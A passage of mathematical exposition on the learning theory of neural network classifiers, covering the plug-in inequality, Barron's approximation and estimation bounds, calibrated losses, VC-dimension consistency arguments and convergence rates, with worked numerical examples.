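Barron's theorem bounds the distance between a network and a target function, but the risk of a classifier is the probability that it predicts the wrong label. The simplest way to connect the two is to take the conditional probability $\eta$ as the target. Given a network $g$ that approximates $\eta$, the plug-in classifier predicts $+1$ wherever $g(x) \ge 1/2$ and $-1$ elsewhere.

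### The plug-in inequality

At an input where the plug-in classifier and the Bayes classifier agree, they have the same probability of error. Where they disagree, one errs with probability $\eta(x)$ and the other with probability $1 - \eta(x)$, so the plug-in classifier is worse by $|2\eta(x) - 1|$. If $D$ is the set of inputs where they disagree, the excess risk is therefore

$$2\int_D |\eta(x) - \tfrac12|\, d\mu(x).$$

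On $D$ the number $1/2$ lies between $g(x)$ and $\eta(x)$, so $|\eta(x) - 1/2| \le |g(x) - \eta(x)|$. Hence

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; 2E|g(X) - \eta(X)| \;\le\; 2\,\|g - \eta\|_{L^2(\mu)}.$$

The second step holds because an average is never larger than the root of the average square.

In the toy problem, $\eta$ is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 at three equally likely inputs. An estimate of 0.9, 0.49 and 0.2 gives the wrong label at $b$, which raises the classification error by 0.067. The first bound is 0.073, which is close because 0.49 is just below $1/2$. An estimate of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 gets all three labels right, but the first bound is 0.133 because it also counts estimation errors that do not change the label.

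For a fixed distribution, the excess risk vanishes faster than the $L^2(\mu)$ distance as $g$ approaches $\eta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excess risk is at most $2\|g - \eta\|$ times the square root of the probability of $D$, excluding inputs with $\eta = 1/2$, where both labels are equally good. That probability also tends to zero. The improvement is largest when $\eta$ stays away from $1/2$. If $|\eta(x) - 1/2| \ge \delta$ at every input that occurs, then $|g - \eta| \ge \delta$ on $D$, and the excess risk is at most $2\|g - \eta\|^2/\delta$.

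### Inserting Barron's bound

Let the inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$, and let $C_\eta$ be the Barron constant of $\eta$. Barron's theorem gives a network of width $m$ within $2rC_\eta/\sqrt m$ of $\eta$ in $L^2(\mu)$, so its plug-in classifier has excess risk at most

$$\frac{4rC_\eta}{\sqrt m}.$$

With Barron's improved constant this becomes $2rC_\eta/\sqrt m$. For $C_\eta = 3$, $r = 1$ and $m = 3{,}600$, the original bound is 0.2 and the improved bound is 0.1. Always predicting the more common label has risk at most $1/2$, so for these values of $C_\eta$ and $r$ even the improved bound is useful only when $m$ exceeds 144. The network may output numbers below 0 or above 1, but this is not a problem because the classifier only compares them with $1/2$.

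The substitution works because Barron's bound holds for every $\mu$, so the error can be averaged over the same distribution that generates the inputs. If the bound held only for uniformly distributed inputs, an average squared error of 0.0025 could be concentrated in a region with 1% of the volume, where the average squared error would be 0.25. If the real inputs all fell in that region, the plug-in inequality would give a bound of 1. Nobody has to know $\mu$ at this stage, because the theorem only asserts that a good network exists.

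It also matters that the target is $\eta$ rather than the Bayes classifier, even though only the labels count in the end. Barron notes that a function with a finite constant is continuously differentiable. The Bayes classifier jumps from one label to the other, so if the jump lies inside the region of the inputs, every extension of the classifier has an infinite constant. Noise in the labels usually makes $\eta$ smoother than the classifier.

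For example, let $\eta(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-s x_1})$ on the unit ball, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. This is a logistic unit with Barron constant $s/4$. At $s = 12$ the constant is 3, and $\eta$ rises from about 0.05 to 0.95 as $x_1$ goes from $-0.25$ to $0.25$. At $s = 1{,}200$ the labels are almost free of noise, but the constant is 300, and the improved bound requires 36 million units to guarantee an excess risk of 0.1. The guarantee gets worse as the labels get less noisy, even though the Bayes classifier stays the same and a single threshold unit computes it. In the limit of noise-free labels, $\eta$ jumps from 0 to 1 and the bound is infinite. The bound can be finite for noise-free labels if there is a gap between the classes, because $\eta$ can then rise smoothly inside the gap, where no inputs occur. Its constant depends on how narrow the gap is.

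### The logistic loss

A network trained on the logistic loss outputs an estimate $f(x)$ of the log-odds $\ln(\eta/(1 - \eta))$. The corresponding probability is $p(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-f(x)})$. At a given input, the expected loss is

$$\eta\ln(1 + e^{-f}) + (1 - \eta)\ln(1 + e^{f}) = -\eta\ln p - (1 - \eta)\ln(1 - p).$$

The smallest value of this is at $p = \eta$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta, p) = \eta\ln\frac{\eta}{p} + (1 - \eta)\ln\frac{1 - \eta}{1 - p},$$

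the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted label probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The excess logistic risk of $f$ is thus exactly the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\eta(x), p(x))$ over the inputs.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a squared distance, $\mathrm{KL}(\eta, p) \ge 2(\eta - p)^2$. For two labels the proof takes one derivative. The difference between the two sides is zero at $p = \eta$, and its derivative in $p$ is

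$$(p - \eta)\Big(\frac{1}{p(1 - p)} - 4\Big).$$

The second factor is never negative, because $p(1 - p) \le 1/4$. The difference therefore falls until $p = \eta$ and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. Since $p \ge 1/2$ exactly when $f \ge 0$, the sign of $f$ is the plug-in classifier for $p$. Combining the two inequalities, as Ji and colleagues do, gives

$$\tfrac12(\text{excess classification risk})^2 \;\le\; 2\int (p - \eta)^2\, d\mu \;\le\; \text{excess logistic risk}.$$

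An excess logistic risk of 0.005 implies a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 in the predicted probabilities and an excess classification risk of at most 0.1.

The table shows the chain evaluated for three predictors in the toy problem. The last outputs 10, 10 and $-10$, so it predicts the right label with very high confidence at every input.

| Predicted probabilities at $a$, $b$, $c$ | Excess classification risk | Half its square | Twice the mean squared probability error | Excess logistic risk |
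|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0133 | 0.0198 |
| 0.9, 0.45, 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.0022 | 0.0150 | 0.0151 |
| almost 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 1.83 |

The second predictor has a lower logistic risk than the first but makes a mistake that the first avoids. The chain also does not hold in reverse, because the third predictor classifies perfectly with a logistic risk far from the optimum. Only a small enough excess logistic risk guarantees correct labels, and in this problem any value below 0.0067 guarantees all three.

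Barron's theorem also applies directly to the log-odds, if they have a finite Barron constant $C$. At each input, the expected logistic loss is smallest when $f$ equals the log-odds, and its second derivative in $f$ is $p(1 - p) \le 1/4$, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most $e^2/8$. With the improved constant, the excess logistic risk of the best network of width $m$ is then at most $(rC)^2/(8m)$. In the example with $s = 12$, the log-odds are $12x_1$, a linear function with constant 12. The best network with 3,600 units therefore has an excess logistic risk of at most 0.005 and an excess classification risk of at most 0.1, the same figure as before.

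### Which losses lead to the right labels

The logistic loss falls under a general theory that Tong Zhang started in 2004 and Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe extended in 2006. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (Ko, Suh and Huo, 2023) restates its main definitions. For a loss $\phi(y f(x))$, let $H(\eta)$ be the smallest expected loss at an input with conditional probability $\eta$, and let $H^-(\eta)$ be the smallest expected loss among outputs with the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$.

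A convex loss qualifies if it has a negative derivative at 0, as the logistic loss does. The perceptron loss $\max(0, -yf)$ does not qualify. Its expected value at $f = 0$ is zero, the minimum, for every $\eta$, so a predictor with the wrong sign everywhere can get arbitrarily close to the minimum if its outputs are small enough.

The size of the gap determines how strong the guarantee is. Define

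$$\psi(\theta) = H^-\Big(\frac{1 + \theta}{2}\Big) - H\Big(\frac{1 + \theta}{2}\Big),$$

and if this is not convex, replace it by the largest convex function below it (strictly, the largest that is also lower semicontinuous). An input with the wrong sign adds $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$ to the classification risk and at least $\psi(\theta)$ to the risk for $\phi$. Because $\psi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality carries this over to averages, so $\psi(\text{excess classification risk})$ is at most the excess risk for $\phi$.

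For the logistic loss the best output with the wrong sign is essentially 0, which costs $\ln 2$, and

$$\psi(\theta) = \tfrac12\big[(1 + \theta)\ln(1 + \theta) + (1 - \theta)\ln(1 - \theta)\big] \ge \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Solving $\psi(\theta) = 0.005$ gives 0.0999, so the bound from the elementary chain is almost as tight for small excess risks. A substantially better bound requires an assumption about the noise. Suppose the probability that $\eta(X)$ is within $t$ of $1/2$, but not equal to it, is at most of order $t^\alpha$. Then the excess classification risk is at most a constant times the excess logistic risk raised to the power $(1 + \alpha)/(2 + \alpha)$. This exponent is $1/2$ without any assumption ($\alpha = 0$) and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

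### Arbitrary conditional probabilities

Many distributions have an $\eta$ with an infinite Barron constant, but networks can still come arbitrarily close to the logistic Bayes risk. Ji and colleagues prove this in three steps for any measurable $\eta$ and bounded inputs. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes risk, let $\tau = \min(\varepsilon/4, 1/2)$.

The log-odds are the ideal output, but they are infinite wherever $\eta$ is 0 or 1, and a network's outputs are finite. The first step is therefore to clip $\eta$ to the range from $\tau$ to $1 - \tau$. This keeps the log-odds within $\ln((1 - \tau)/\tau)$ of zero and adds at most $\tau/(1 - \tau) \le 2\tau$ to the logistic risk. As $\tau$ shrinks, the bound $2\tau$ falls in proportion, while the range of the outputs grows only logarithmically. The outputs stay within about 4.6 of zero when $\tau = 0.01$ and within about 6.9 when $\tau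 = 0.001$.

The clipped log-odds may still be discontinuous. By Lusin's theorem, for any bounded measurable function there is a continuous function with the same bound that equals it except on a set of inputs of arbitrarily small probability. On that set the loss is at most $\ln 2$ plus the continuous function's largest absolute value, so if the set has probability at most $\tau$ divided by that sum, the second step adds at most $\tau$ to the expected loss.

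The third step approximates the continuous function uniformly to within $\tau$, which universal approximation theorems allow. The slope of the logistic loss is at most 1, so the risk changes by at most $\tau$ again. Telgarsky uses this kind of reduction for any loss with bounded slope. The total is $2\tau + \tau + \tau \le \varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.005$ we get $\tau = 0.00125$, outputs of size at most 6.7 and an exceptional set of probability at most 0.00017. Lusin's theorem does not limit how steep the continuous function is. Wherever $\eta$ jumps along a boundary, the continuous function has to cross the jump inside a thin strip, and all the strips together must contain less than 0.02% of the inputs. The width of the network depends on the steepness, so the argument proves that the approximation error vanishes as the width grows, but it gives no rate.

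### Arbitrarily slow convergence

No argument can give a convergence rate that holds for every distribution, as Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) conclude. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) proved that for any learning rule and any positive sequence $a_n$ that tends to zero, there is a fixed distribution for which the rule's error exceeds the Bayes risk by more than $a_n$ for infinitely many $n$. Cesa-Bianchi's no-free-lunch theorem strengthens this to every $n$.

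The proof for a single sample size $n$ is short. Let the input be one of $K$ equally likely integers, and let one fair coin flip per integer fix its label. The Bayes risk is zero, since the input determines the label. But a learner can only guess the label of an integer it has not seen, so its expected error is at least $\frac12(1 - 1/K)^n$. With $n = 10^8$ examples and $K = 10^{10}$, this bound is about 0.495.

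In this example $K$ has to grow with $n$, but, as Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out, the slow-rate theorem uses the same distribution for all $n$. Such a distribution can be built on infinitely many integers with decreasing probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$. After $n$ examples the learner has seen at most $n$ of the integers, so the unseen ones have total probability at least $p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + \cdots$, and it errs on about half of that. For a target sequence $a_n$, one chooses the $p_i$ so that this sum is at least $8a_n$ and no single integer dominates it. The chance that the coin flips that set the labels leave the learner with a risk below $2a_n$ is then at most $e^{-2n}$. These chances sum to about 0.16 over all $n$, so at least one set of labels keeps the expected risk above $a_n$ at every sample size.

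Assumptions about $\mu$ alone do not help. Replacing each integer $i$ with a subinterval of length $p_i$ makes the inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ then jumps between 0 and 1 on ever shorter subintervals. A finite Barron constant rules this out, because the slope of $\eta$ never exceeds $C_\eta$, so a change from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least $1/C_\eta$.

When $C_f$ is finite, Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* bounds the mean squared error of a network fitted to $n$ examples by a quantity of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\ln n}$. Applying this to $\eta$, with the labels coded as 0 and 1, bounds the excess classification risk by a quantity of order $\sqrt{C_\eta}\,\big((d/n)\ln n\big)^{1/4}$. Ignoring logarithms, cutting this bound to a tenth takes $10^4$ times as much data in any dimension, compared with $10^{11}$ times as much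 at the Lipschitz rate for $d = 10$.

Ko and colleagues prove a rate for networks that minimise the logistic loss, for a larger class of $\eta$ that includes discontinuous functions. The excess risk is of order $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(3(2+\alpha))}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the noise exponent. The rate improves from $n^{-1/6}$ without a noise assumption towards $n^{-1/3}$ as $\alpha$ grows, and the exponent again does not depend on $d$. A lower bound for the same class matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

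A rate of this kind gives a guarantee at a particular $n$ only if we can bound $C_\eta$. Any labelling of finitely many points extends to a smooth function with a finite Barron constant, so the example with $10^{10}$ integers has one too, but it is so large that $10^8$ examples are of almost no use.

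## Consistency when the best-fitting network is chosen

The network that Barron's theorem and the plug-in inequality describe depends on $\eta$, which a learner with only $n$ labelled examples does not know. The most direct rule for the learner is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses one of the networks of width $m$ that make the fewest errors on the examples. Farago and Lugosi (1993) proved in *Strong universal consistency of neural network classifiers* that this rule is strongly universally consistent if the width grows with the sample size at a suitable rate.

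Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give the proof for threshold units. Let $\mathcal C_m$ be the set of classifiers that predict $+1$ exactly where some network of width $m$ exceeds $1/2$, let $L(g)$ be the risk of $g$, and let $g_n$ be the member of $\mathcal C_m$ with the fewest training errors. Then

$$L(g_n) - L^* = \Big[L(g_n) - \inf_{g \in \mathcal C_m} L(g)\Big] + \Big[\inf_{g \in \mathcal C_m} L(g) - L^*\Big].$$

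The second bracket is the approximation error. Networks can come arbitrarily close to $\eta$ in average absolute error for every input distribution, so by the plug-in inequality it tends to zero as $m$ grows. The first bracket, the estimation error, limits how fast $m$ may grow.

### Counting the ways to label a sample

The training error of one fixed classifier is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, it differs from the true risk by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This bound does not cover $g_n$, because the rule picks $g_n$ for its low training error, which may be partly due to chance. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds simultaneously for all of the infinitely many classifiers in $\mathcal C_m$.

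On $n$ given inputs, however, they produce only finitely many different labellings. The shatter coefficient $S(m, n)$ is the largest number of labellings that $\mathcal C_m$ can produce on any $n$ inputs. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that this number can stand in for the number of classifiers. (Two classifiers with the same labels on the sample can still have different true risks. Their argument gets round this by comparing the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample.) In the form that Devroye and colleagues use,

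$$P\Big\{L(g_n) - \inf_{g \in \mathcal C_m} L(g) > \varepsilon\Big\} \le 8\, S(m, n)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/128}.$$

A set of classifiers shatters a group of points if it can label them in every possible way. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. A single threshold unit with two inputs draws a line in the plane and labels the two sides. It can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it can't label any set of four points in every way. If one point lies inside the triangle of the other three, no line cuts it off alone. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and with $d$ inputs it is $d + 1$.

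If a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, the number of ways it can label $n$ points grows only polynomially in $n$ once $n$ exceeds that dimension. Lines can label 1,000 points in the plane in at most 999,002 of the $2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$ possible ways.

For networks, Eric Baum proved in 1988 that the VC dimension is at least $2\lfloor m/2 \rfloor d$. When $m$ is even, a network can separate any subset of $md$ points from the rest, provided no $d + 1$ of the points lie on one hyperplane. A subset of at most half the points can be divided into at most $m/2$ groups of at most $d$ points. Each group lies on a hyperplane that misses all the other points. Two threshold units that face opposite ways mark a thin strip around this hyperplane, so $m$ units are enough to mark all the groups. For a larger subset, the network marks the complement and flips the signs.

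Baum and David Haussler bounded the number of labellings from above a year later. A single hidden unit can split $n$ points in at most $(ne/(d+1))^{d+1}$ ways, so $m$ units together have at most that number to the power $m$. For each of these combinations, the output unit can label the points in at most $(ne/(m+1))^{m+1}$ ways. Multiplying gives

$$S(m, n) \le (ne)^{md + 2m + 1},$$

where the exponent is the number of adjustable parameters. The VC dimension is then at most $2W\log_2(eW)$ with $W = md + 2m + 1$. A network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,201 parameters, and its VC dimension lies between 1,000 and about 28,000.

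### How fast the width may grow

Putting the count into the probability bound gives

$$8\,(ne)^{md + 2m + 1}\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/128}.$$

The first factor grows like $e^{m(d+2)\ln n}$ and the second shrinks like $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/128}$. If $m \ln n / n$ tends to zero, the second wins for every $\varepsilon$, and by a margin large enough for the bounds to have a finite sum over $n$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the estimation error then exceeds $\varepsilon$ at only finitely many sample sizes, with probability one. Hence $L(g_n)$ tends to $L^*$ with probability one, for every distribution, if

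$$m \to \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m \ln n}{n} \to 0.$$

A width of about $\sqrt n$ satisfies both conditions. The same argument works for any smaller set of networks. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) adds a capacity constraint and uses the argument to show that, under the same growth condition, the risk converges to the best risk under that constraint.

The theorem describes the limit as the number of examples grows, and its constants are too large for the probability bound to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. With 10 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is above 1 at a million examples even for a single hidden unit. For ten hidden units, it drops below 1 at about 28 million examples.

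Better constants would not change the basic trade-off between width and sample size. *Deep learning* (2021) recalls that the estimation error of empirical risk minimisation is at most of order $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, and that every method of choosing a classifier from the same class has an error of this order for some distribution. Since $V$ is at least about $md$, a guarantee for all distributions requires many more examples than parameters. Baum's construction shows that once $md$ reaches $n$, every labelling of inputs in general position is fitted by some network, so a training error of zero carries no information.

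With a fixed width, consistency fails because the class of networks is too small. *Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (2025) considers target functions drawn at random. For a class of finite VC dimension, the approximation errors concentrate around their mean, so if the mean is not small, the class approximates almost none of the targets well.

### The rate under Barron's condition

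Farago and Lugosi also showed that the exponent in the rate of convergence does not depend on the input dimension if the distribution is smooth enough. Barron's bound yields such a rate in a few lines. If $\eta$ has Barron constant $C$ on the unit ball, the approximation error is of order $C/\sqrt m$, and the count of labellings makes the estimation error of order $\sqrt{(md/n)\ln n}$. The two are equal at

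$$m = C\sqrt{\frac{n}{d \ln n}},$$

and the excess risk is then of order $\sqrt C\,\big((d/n)\ln n\big)^{1/4}$. The power of $n$ is $-1/4$ in every dimension.

### The cost of finding the network

Farago and Lugosi gave a training algorithm that finds the best parameters in time polynomial in $n$, for fixed $m$ and $d$. The search is finite because a threshold unit affects the training error only through how it splits the training inputs. But with 1,000 examples and two inputs, a line can split the examples in about 500,000 ways, so three hidden units allow about $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, even before the outer weights are chosen.

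Devroye and colleagues state that the algorithm's running time is exponential in $md$, which they consider intractable even for the smallest toy problems. Consistency also requires $m$ to grow with $n$, so the running time is no longer polynomial in $n$. The theorem therefore shows that the examples contain enough information to approach the Bayes risk, but it does not provide a practical way to do so.

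### Smooth units and other losses

The counting argument depends on threshold units. For other sigmoidal units the VC dimension can be infinite, even with only two hidden units, as Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag showed by constructing smooth increasing sigmoidal functions with tiny wiggles. The VC dimension is finite for the ordinary logistic unit, but the upper bound that Marek Karpinski and Macintyre reported in 1994 is about 7 billion for the network with 10 inputs and 100 units, compared with 28,000 for threshold units.

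Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger (1995) avoided the VC dimension of the classifiers by changing the loss and limiting the outer weights. With the labels coded as 0 and 1, their rule minimises the average absolute error $|\psi(x_i) - y_i|$ over networks $\psi$ whose outer weights have absolute values that sum to at most $\beta_n$. As Devroye and colleagues present the theorem, the resulting classifier is universally consistent for every non-decreasing sigmoidal unit if

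$$m \to \infty, \qquad \beta_n \to \infty, \qquad \frac{m\,\beta_n^2 \ln(m\beta_n)}{n} \to 0.$$

For example, $m = n^{1/2}$ and $\beta_n = n^{1/8}$ work. The proof measures the size of the class by a covering number, the number of functions needed to come within a given distance of every member on the sample. Because the outer weights are bounded, small changes in a unit's output cause only small changes in the network's output, which limits the covering number even for units whose VC dimension as classifiers is infinite.

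Under the absolute error, a prediction $\psi$ between 0 and 1 at an input with conditional probability $\eta$ has expected loss $\eta(1 - \psi) + (1 - \eta)\psi$. This is linear in $\psi$, so the minimum is at 0 or 1, whichever label is more likely. The best possible absolute error therefore equals the Bayes risk, and the excess classification risk is at most the excess absolute error, with no square root. However, the function to approximate is now the Bayes classifier itself. If it jumps, its Barron constant is infinite, so Barron's theorem gives no rate.

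Squared error is easier to minimise and its target is $\eta$, but minimising it over too small a family can give the wrong classifier. In the toy problem, the estimate 0.9, 0.45, 0.2 has a much smaller squared error than the Bayes classifier's 1, 1, 0, but it mislabels $b$. If the family contained only these two functions, least squares would pick the first, given enough data. This problem disappears as the width grows, because the family then contains functions ever closer to $\eta$.

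Lugosi and Zeger also treated prediction of a real number $Y$ that need not be bounded. Their lemma reduces the estimation error for any $Y$ with finite mean square to the bounded case. *Nonparametric Estimation and Classification Using Radial Basis Function Nets* (Krzyzak, Linder and Lugosi, 1996) restates and proves it. Cutting $Y$ off at a level $A$ changes the root-mean-square error of every function by at most the root-mean-square size of the part cut off, which is small if $A$ is large. So if training and expected errors agree uniformly for every bounded $Y$, they nearly agree for the original $Y$.

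Krzyzak and colleagues apply the same method to radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from a centre instead of the position along a direction. They prove universal consistency, but also show that some smooth, single-peaked units allow no guarantee at a fixed sample size, because for every $n$ and every training algorithm there is a distribution on which the error exceeds the Bayes risk by more than a fixed constant.

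### Barron's estimation theorem

Barron presented his own estimation theorem at a workshop in 1991 and published it in full in 1994. Let $Y$ lie in a known interval of length $b$, and let $f(x)$ be the mean of $Y$ given the input $x$. With labels 0 and 1, $f$ is $\eta$ and $b = 1$. A network of width $m$ fitted to $n$ examples by least squares, with suitable limits on its weights, has mean squared error

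$$E\|f - f_n\|^2 = O\Big(\frac{C_f^2}{m}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{md}{n}\ln n\Big).$$

The first term is the approximation bound. The second is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, times a logarithm.

Barron obtains the second term by rounding the parameters to a grid. He assumes that the sigmoidal function has bounded slope, which rules out threshold units, and he limits the inner weights to growing no faster than a power of $m$. Rounding to precision $\varepsilon$ then changes the network's output by at most a constant times $C_f\varepsilon$ at every input. The logarithm of the number of networks on the grid is of order $md \ln n$, or about $\ln n$ per parameter.

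It remains to bound the error of least squares over $K$ candidates. For classification errors the corresponding term would be of order $\sqrt{(\ln K)/n}$, whereas here it is $(\ln K)/n$. The reason is a special property of the squared loss. For a candidate $g$ with values in the same interval as $Y$,

$$(Y - g)^2 - (Y - f)^2 = (f - g)(2Y - f - g).$$

The mean of this difference is $\|f - g\|^2$. Its variance is at most $4b^2\|f - g\|^2$, because the second factor is never larger than $2b$. The comparison between $g$ and $f$ therefore gets less noisy as $g$ gets closer to $f$, so least squares can distinguish good candidates much more sharply than it could if the noise level were fixed. Barron clips the network's outputs to keep the candidates inside the interval.

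Both terms in the theorem equal $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\ln n}$ at the width $m = C_f\sqrt{n/(d\ln n)}$, which also balanced the errors for empirical risk minimisation. The plug-in inequality uses the square root of their sum, so both methods give the same order, $n^{-1/4}$ up to a logarithm, for the excess classification risk.

For squared error, the theorem's rate compares well with that of older methods, which combine $m$ fixed functions. In the worst case over Barron's class, their approximation error is of order at least $m^{-2/d}$, and adding an estimation error of order $m/n$ gives a rate of at best $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. In ten dimensions this is $n^{-1/6}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as much data. At the network's rate of $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms, it takes a hundred times as much.

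### A worked example

With $d = 10$ inputs, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ examples and $C_f = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, the bound on the constant of the ten-dimensional Gaussian, the quantity $(d/n)\ln n$ is about 0.000138 and its square root is about 0.0118. The best width is $3.16/0.0118 \approx 270$ units. This gives 3,241 parameters, with about 300 examples per parameter. The squared error is of order $3.16 \times 0.0118 \approx 0.037$.

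If the target is $\eta$, the plug-in inequality turns this into an excess classification risk of at most $2\sqrt{0.037} \approx 0.39$. This is a weak guarantee, since always predicting the more common label has excess risk at most $1/2$. This calculation also leaves out the constants. Counting both terms of the theorem with constant 1 doubles the bound on the squared error to 0.074 and raises the bound on the excess risk to 0.55, which is weaker than the bound for always predicting the more common label. The table repeats the first calculation for other sample sizes.

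| Examples | Width | Order of the squared error | Bound on the excess classification risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 33 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| $10^6$ | 270 | 0.037 | 0.39 |
| $10^8$ | 2,330 | 0.0043 | 0.13 |
| $10^{10}$ | 20,800 | 0.00048 | 0.044 |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the squared error by a factor of 8 to 9, but cuts the classification bound by a factor of only about 3. The classification bound reaches 0.1 at about 310 million examples and 0.01 at nearly 5 trillion.

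(The theorem in the 1994 paper is for inputs in the cube with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, and replaces $|\omega|$ in the constant by the sum of the absolute coordinates of $\omega$. The Gaussian's constant is then about 8, and the best width at a million examples is about 680.)

Much of the slowness comes from the square root, which covers the case where $\eta$ is close to $1/2$ at most inputs. If $\eta$ is always at least 0.4 away from $1/2$, the excess risk is at most $2/0.4 = 5$ times the squared error. This bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, and is 0.19 at a million examples and 0.02 at a hundred million.

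Later work on deep networks shows the same effect in more detail. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (2025) quotes a bound for sparse deep networks that minimise the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - yf(x))$. If $\eta$ is Lipschitz and the probability that $\eta(X)$ is within $t$ of $1/2$ is of order $t^q$, the bound on the excess risk is of order $n^{-(q+1)/(q+2+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 10$, the fraction $(q+1)/(q+2+d)$ is $1/12$ when $q = 0$, $1/2$ when $q = 10$, and close to 1 when $q$ is very large.

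### Choosing the width without knowing the constant

The best width depends on $C_f$, which nobody knows in practice. Barron lets the data choose the width by adding a complexity penalty to the training error. The estimator minimises, over all widths and all networks on the grid,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\, L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the complexities $L(\theta)$ must satisfy $\sum_\theta e^{-L(\theta)} \le 1$, where the sum runs over every candidate of every width. We can read $e^{-L(\theta)}$ as a prior probability, or $L(\theta)$ as the length of a code that identifies the network. Under this condition, each candidate can have its own error probability, proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$, and the total stays bounded even though there are infinitely many candidates.

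For a network of width $m$, $L(\theta)$ is the sum of a term of order $md\ln n$ for the parameters, $2\ln(1 + m)$ for specifying the width, and a similar term for specifying a bound on the outer weights. At 270 units the width term is about 11 and the parameter term is in the tens of thousands, so not knowing the right width adds very little to $L(\theta)$.

The theorem compares this estimator with the best compromise available to someone who knew $f$, namely the smallest possible value of

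$$\|f - f_\theta\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}L(\theta).$$

The estimator's expected squared error is at most 7 times that value if $\lambda = 2b^2$, and at most 2.5 times if $\lambda = 3b^2$. By Barron's approximation theorem, for each width $m$ there is a network whose first term is at most a multiple of $C_f^2/m$. The expected squared error is therefore at most of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\ln n}$, and the estimator does not require $C_f$ as an input.

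In the worked example, again with all constants equal to 1, the approximation term and the penalty balance at about 270 units. Going from 135 to 270 units lowers the approximation term by 0.037 and raises the penalty by 0.019, so their sum falls. Going from 270 to 540 units lowers the approximation term by a further 0.019 but raises the penalty by 0.037, so the sum rises. For a function with ten times the Barron constant, the approximation term would be a hundred times larger at each width, and the best width under the same penalty would be about 2,700 units.

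One can start from a prior density on all the parameters instead of a grid with limits on the weights. Barron shows that independent Cauchy distributions work, because their heavy tails keep the penalty for large weights moderate. A normal distribution with fixed variance does not satisfy his condition, because the network needs inner weights that grow with $m$ and the penalty for these would be too high. He suggests increasing the variance of these weights as the network widens. He also notes an extension by Daniel McCaffrey and Ronald Gallant that removes the grid for least squares with bounded weights.

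### Networks of any width

In both theorems the estimation error grows with the number of units, so the network must have fewer parameters than there are examples. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, limit the size of the weights instead. Their estimator is least squares over ReLU networks $\sum_k a_k \max(0, w_k \cdot x + b_k)$ that satisfy

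$$\sum_k |a_k|\,\|(w_k, b_k)\| \le M.$$

The target is a function in the infinite-width ReLU space with norm at most 1, and $M$ can be any constant of at least 1. With high probability, the estimator clipped to the range of the bounded outputs $Y$ has squared error of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for every width above order $n^{d/(2d+3)}$. With 10 inputs and a million examples, the minimum width is about 400 units, ignoring constants. The same guarantee holds with a million units or infinitely many.

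The proof measures the class by its Rademacher complexity, the average of the best correlation that its members can achieve with random signs on the sample. For networks with weight limit $M$ this is of order $M/\sqrt n$ whatever the width, which leads to a squared error of order $n^{-1/2}$, Barron's rate. The VC dimension cannot explain this result, because networks of unlimited width can label any number of points in every way under this constraint, by making tiny deviations above and below $1/2$. Such deviations barely improve the least-squares fit, which depends on the size of the outputs.

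To improve on it, Yang and Zhou consider only differences between functions that are within distance $\delta$ of each other. With $M$ fixed and logarithms ignored, the complexity of this smaller set is of order $\delta^{3/(d+3)}/\sqrt n$. The squared error $\delta^2$ settles where the two quantities are equal:

$$\delta^2 = \frac{\delta^{3/(d+3)}}{\sqrt n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta^2 = n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}.$$

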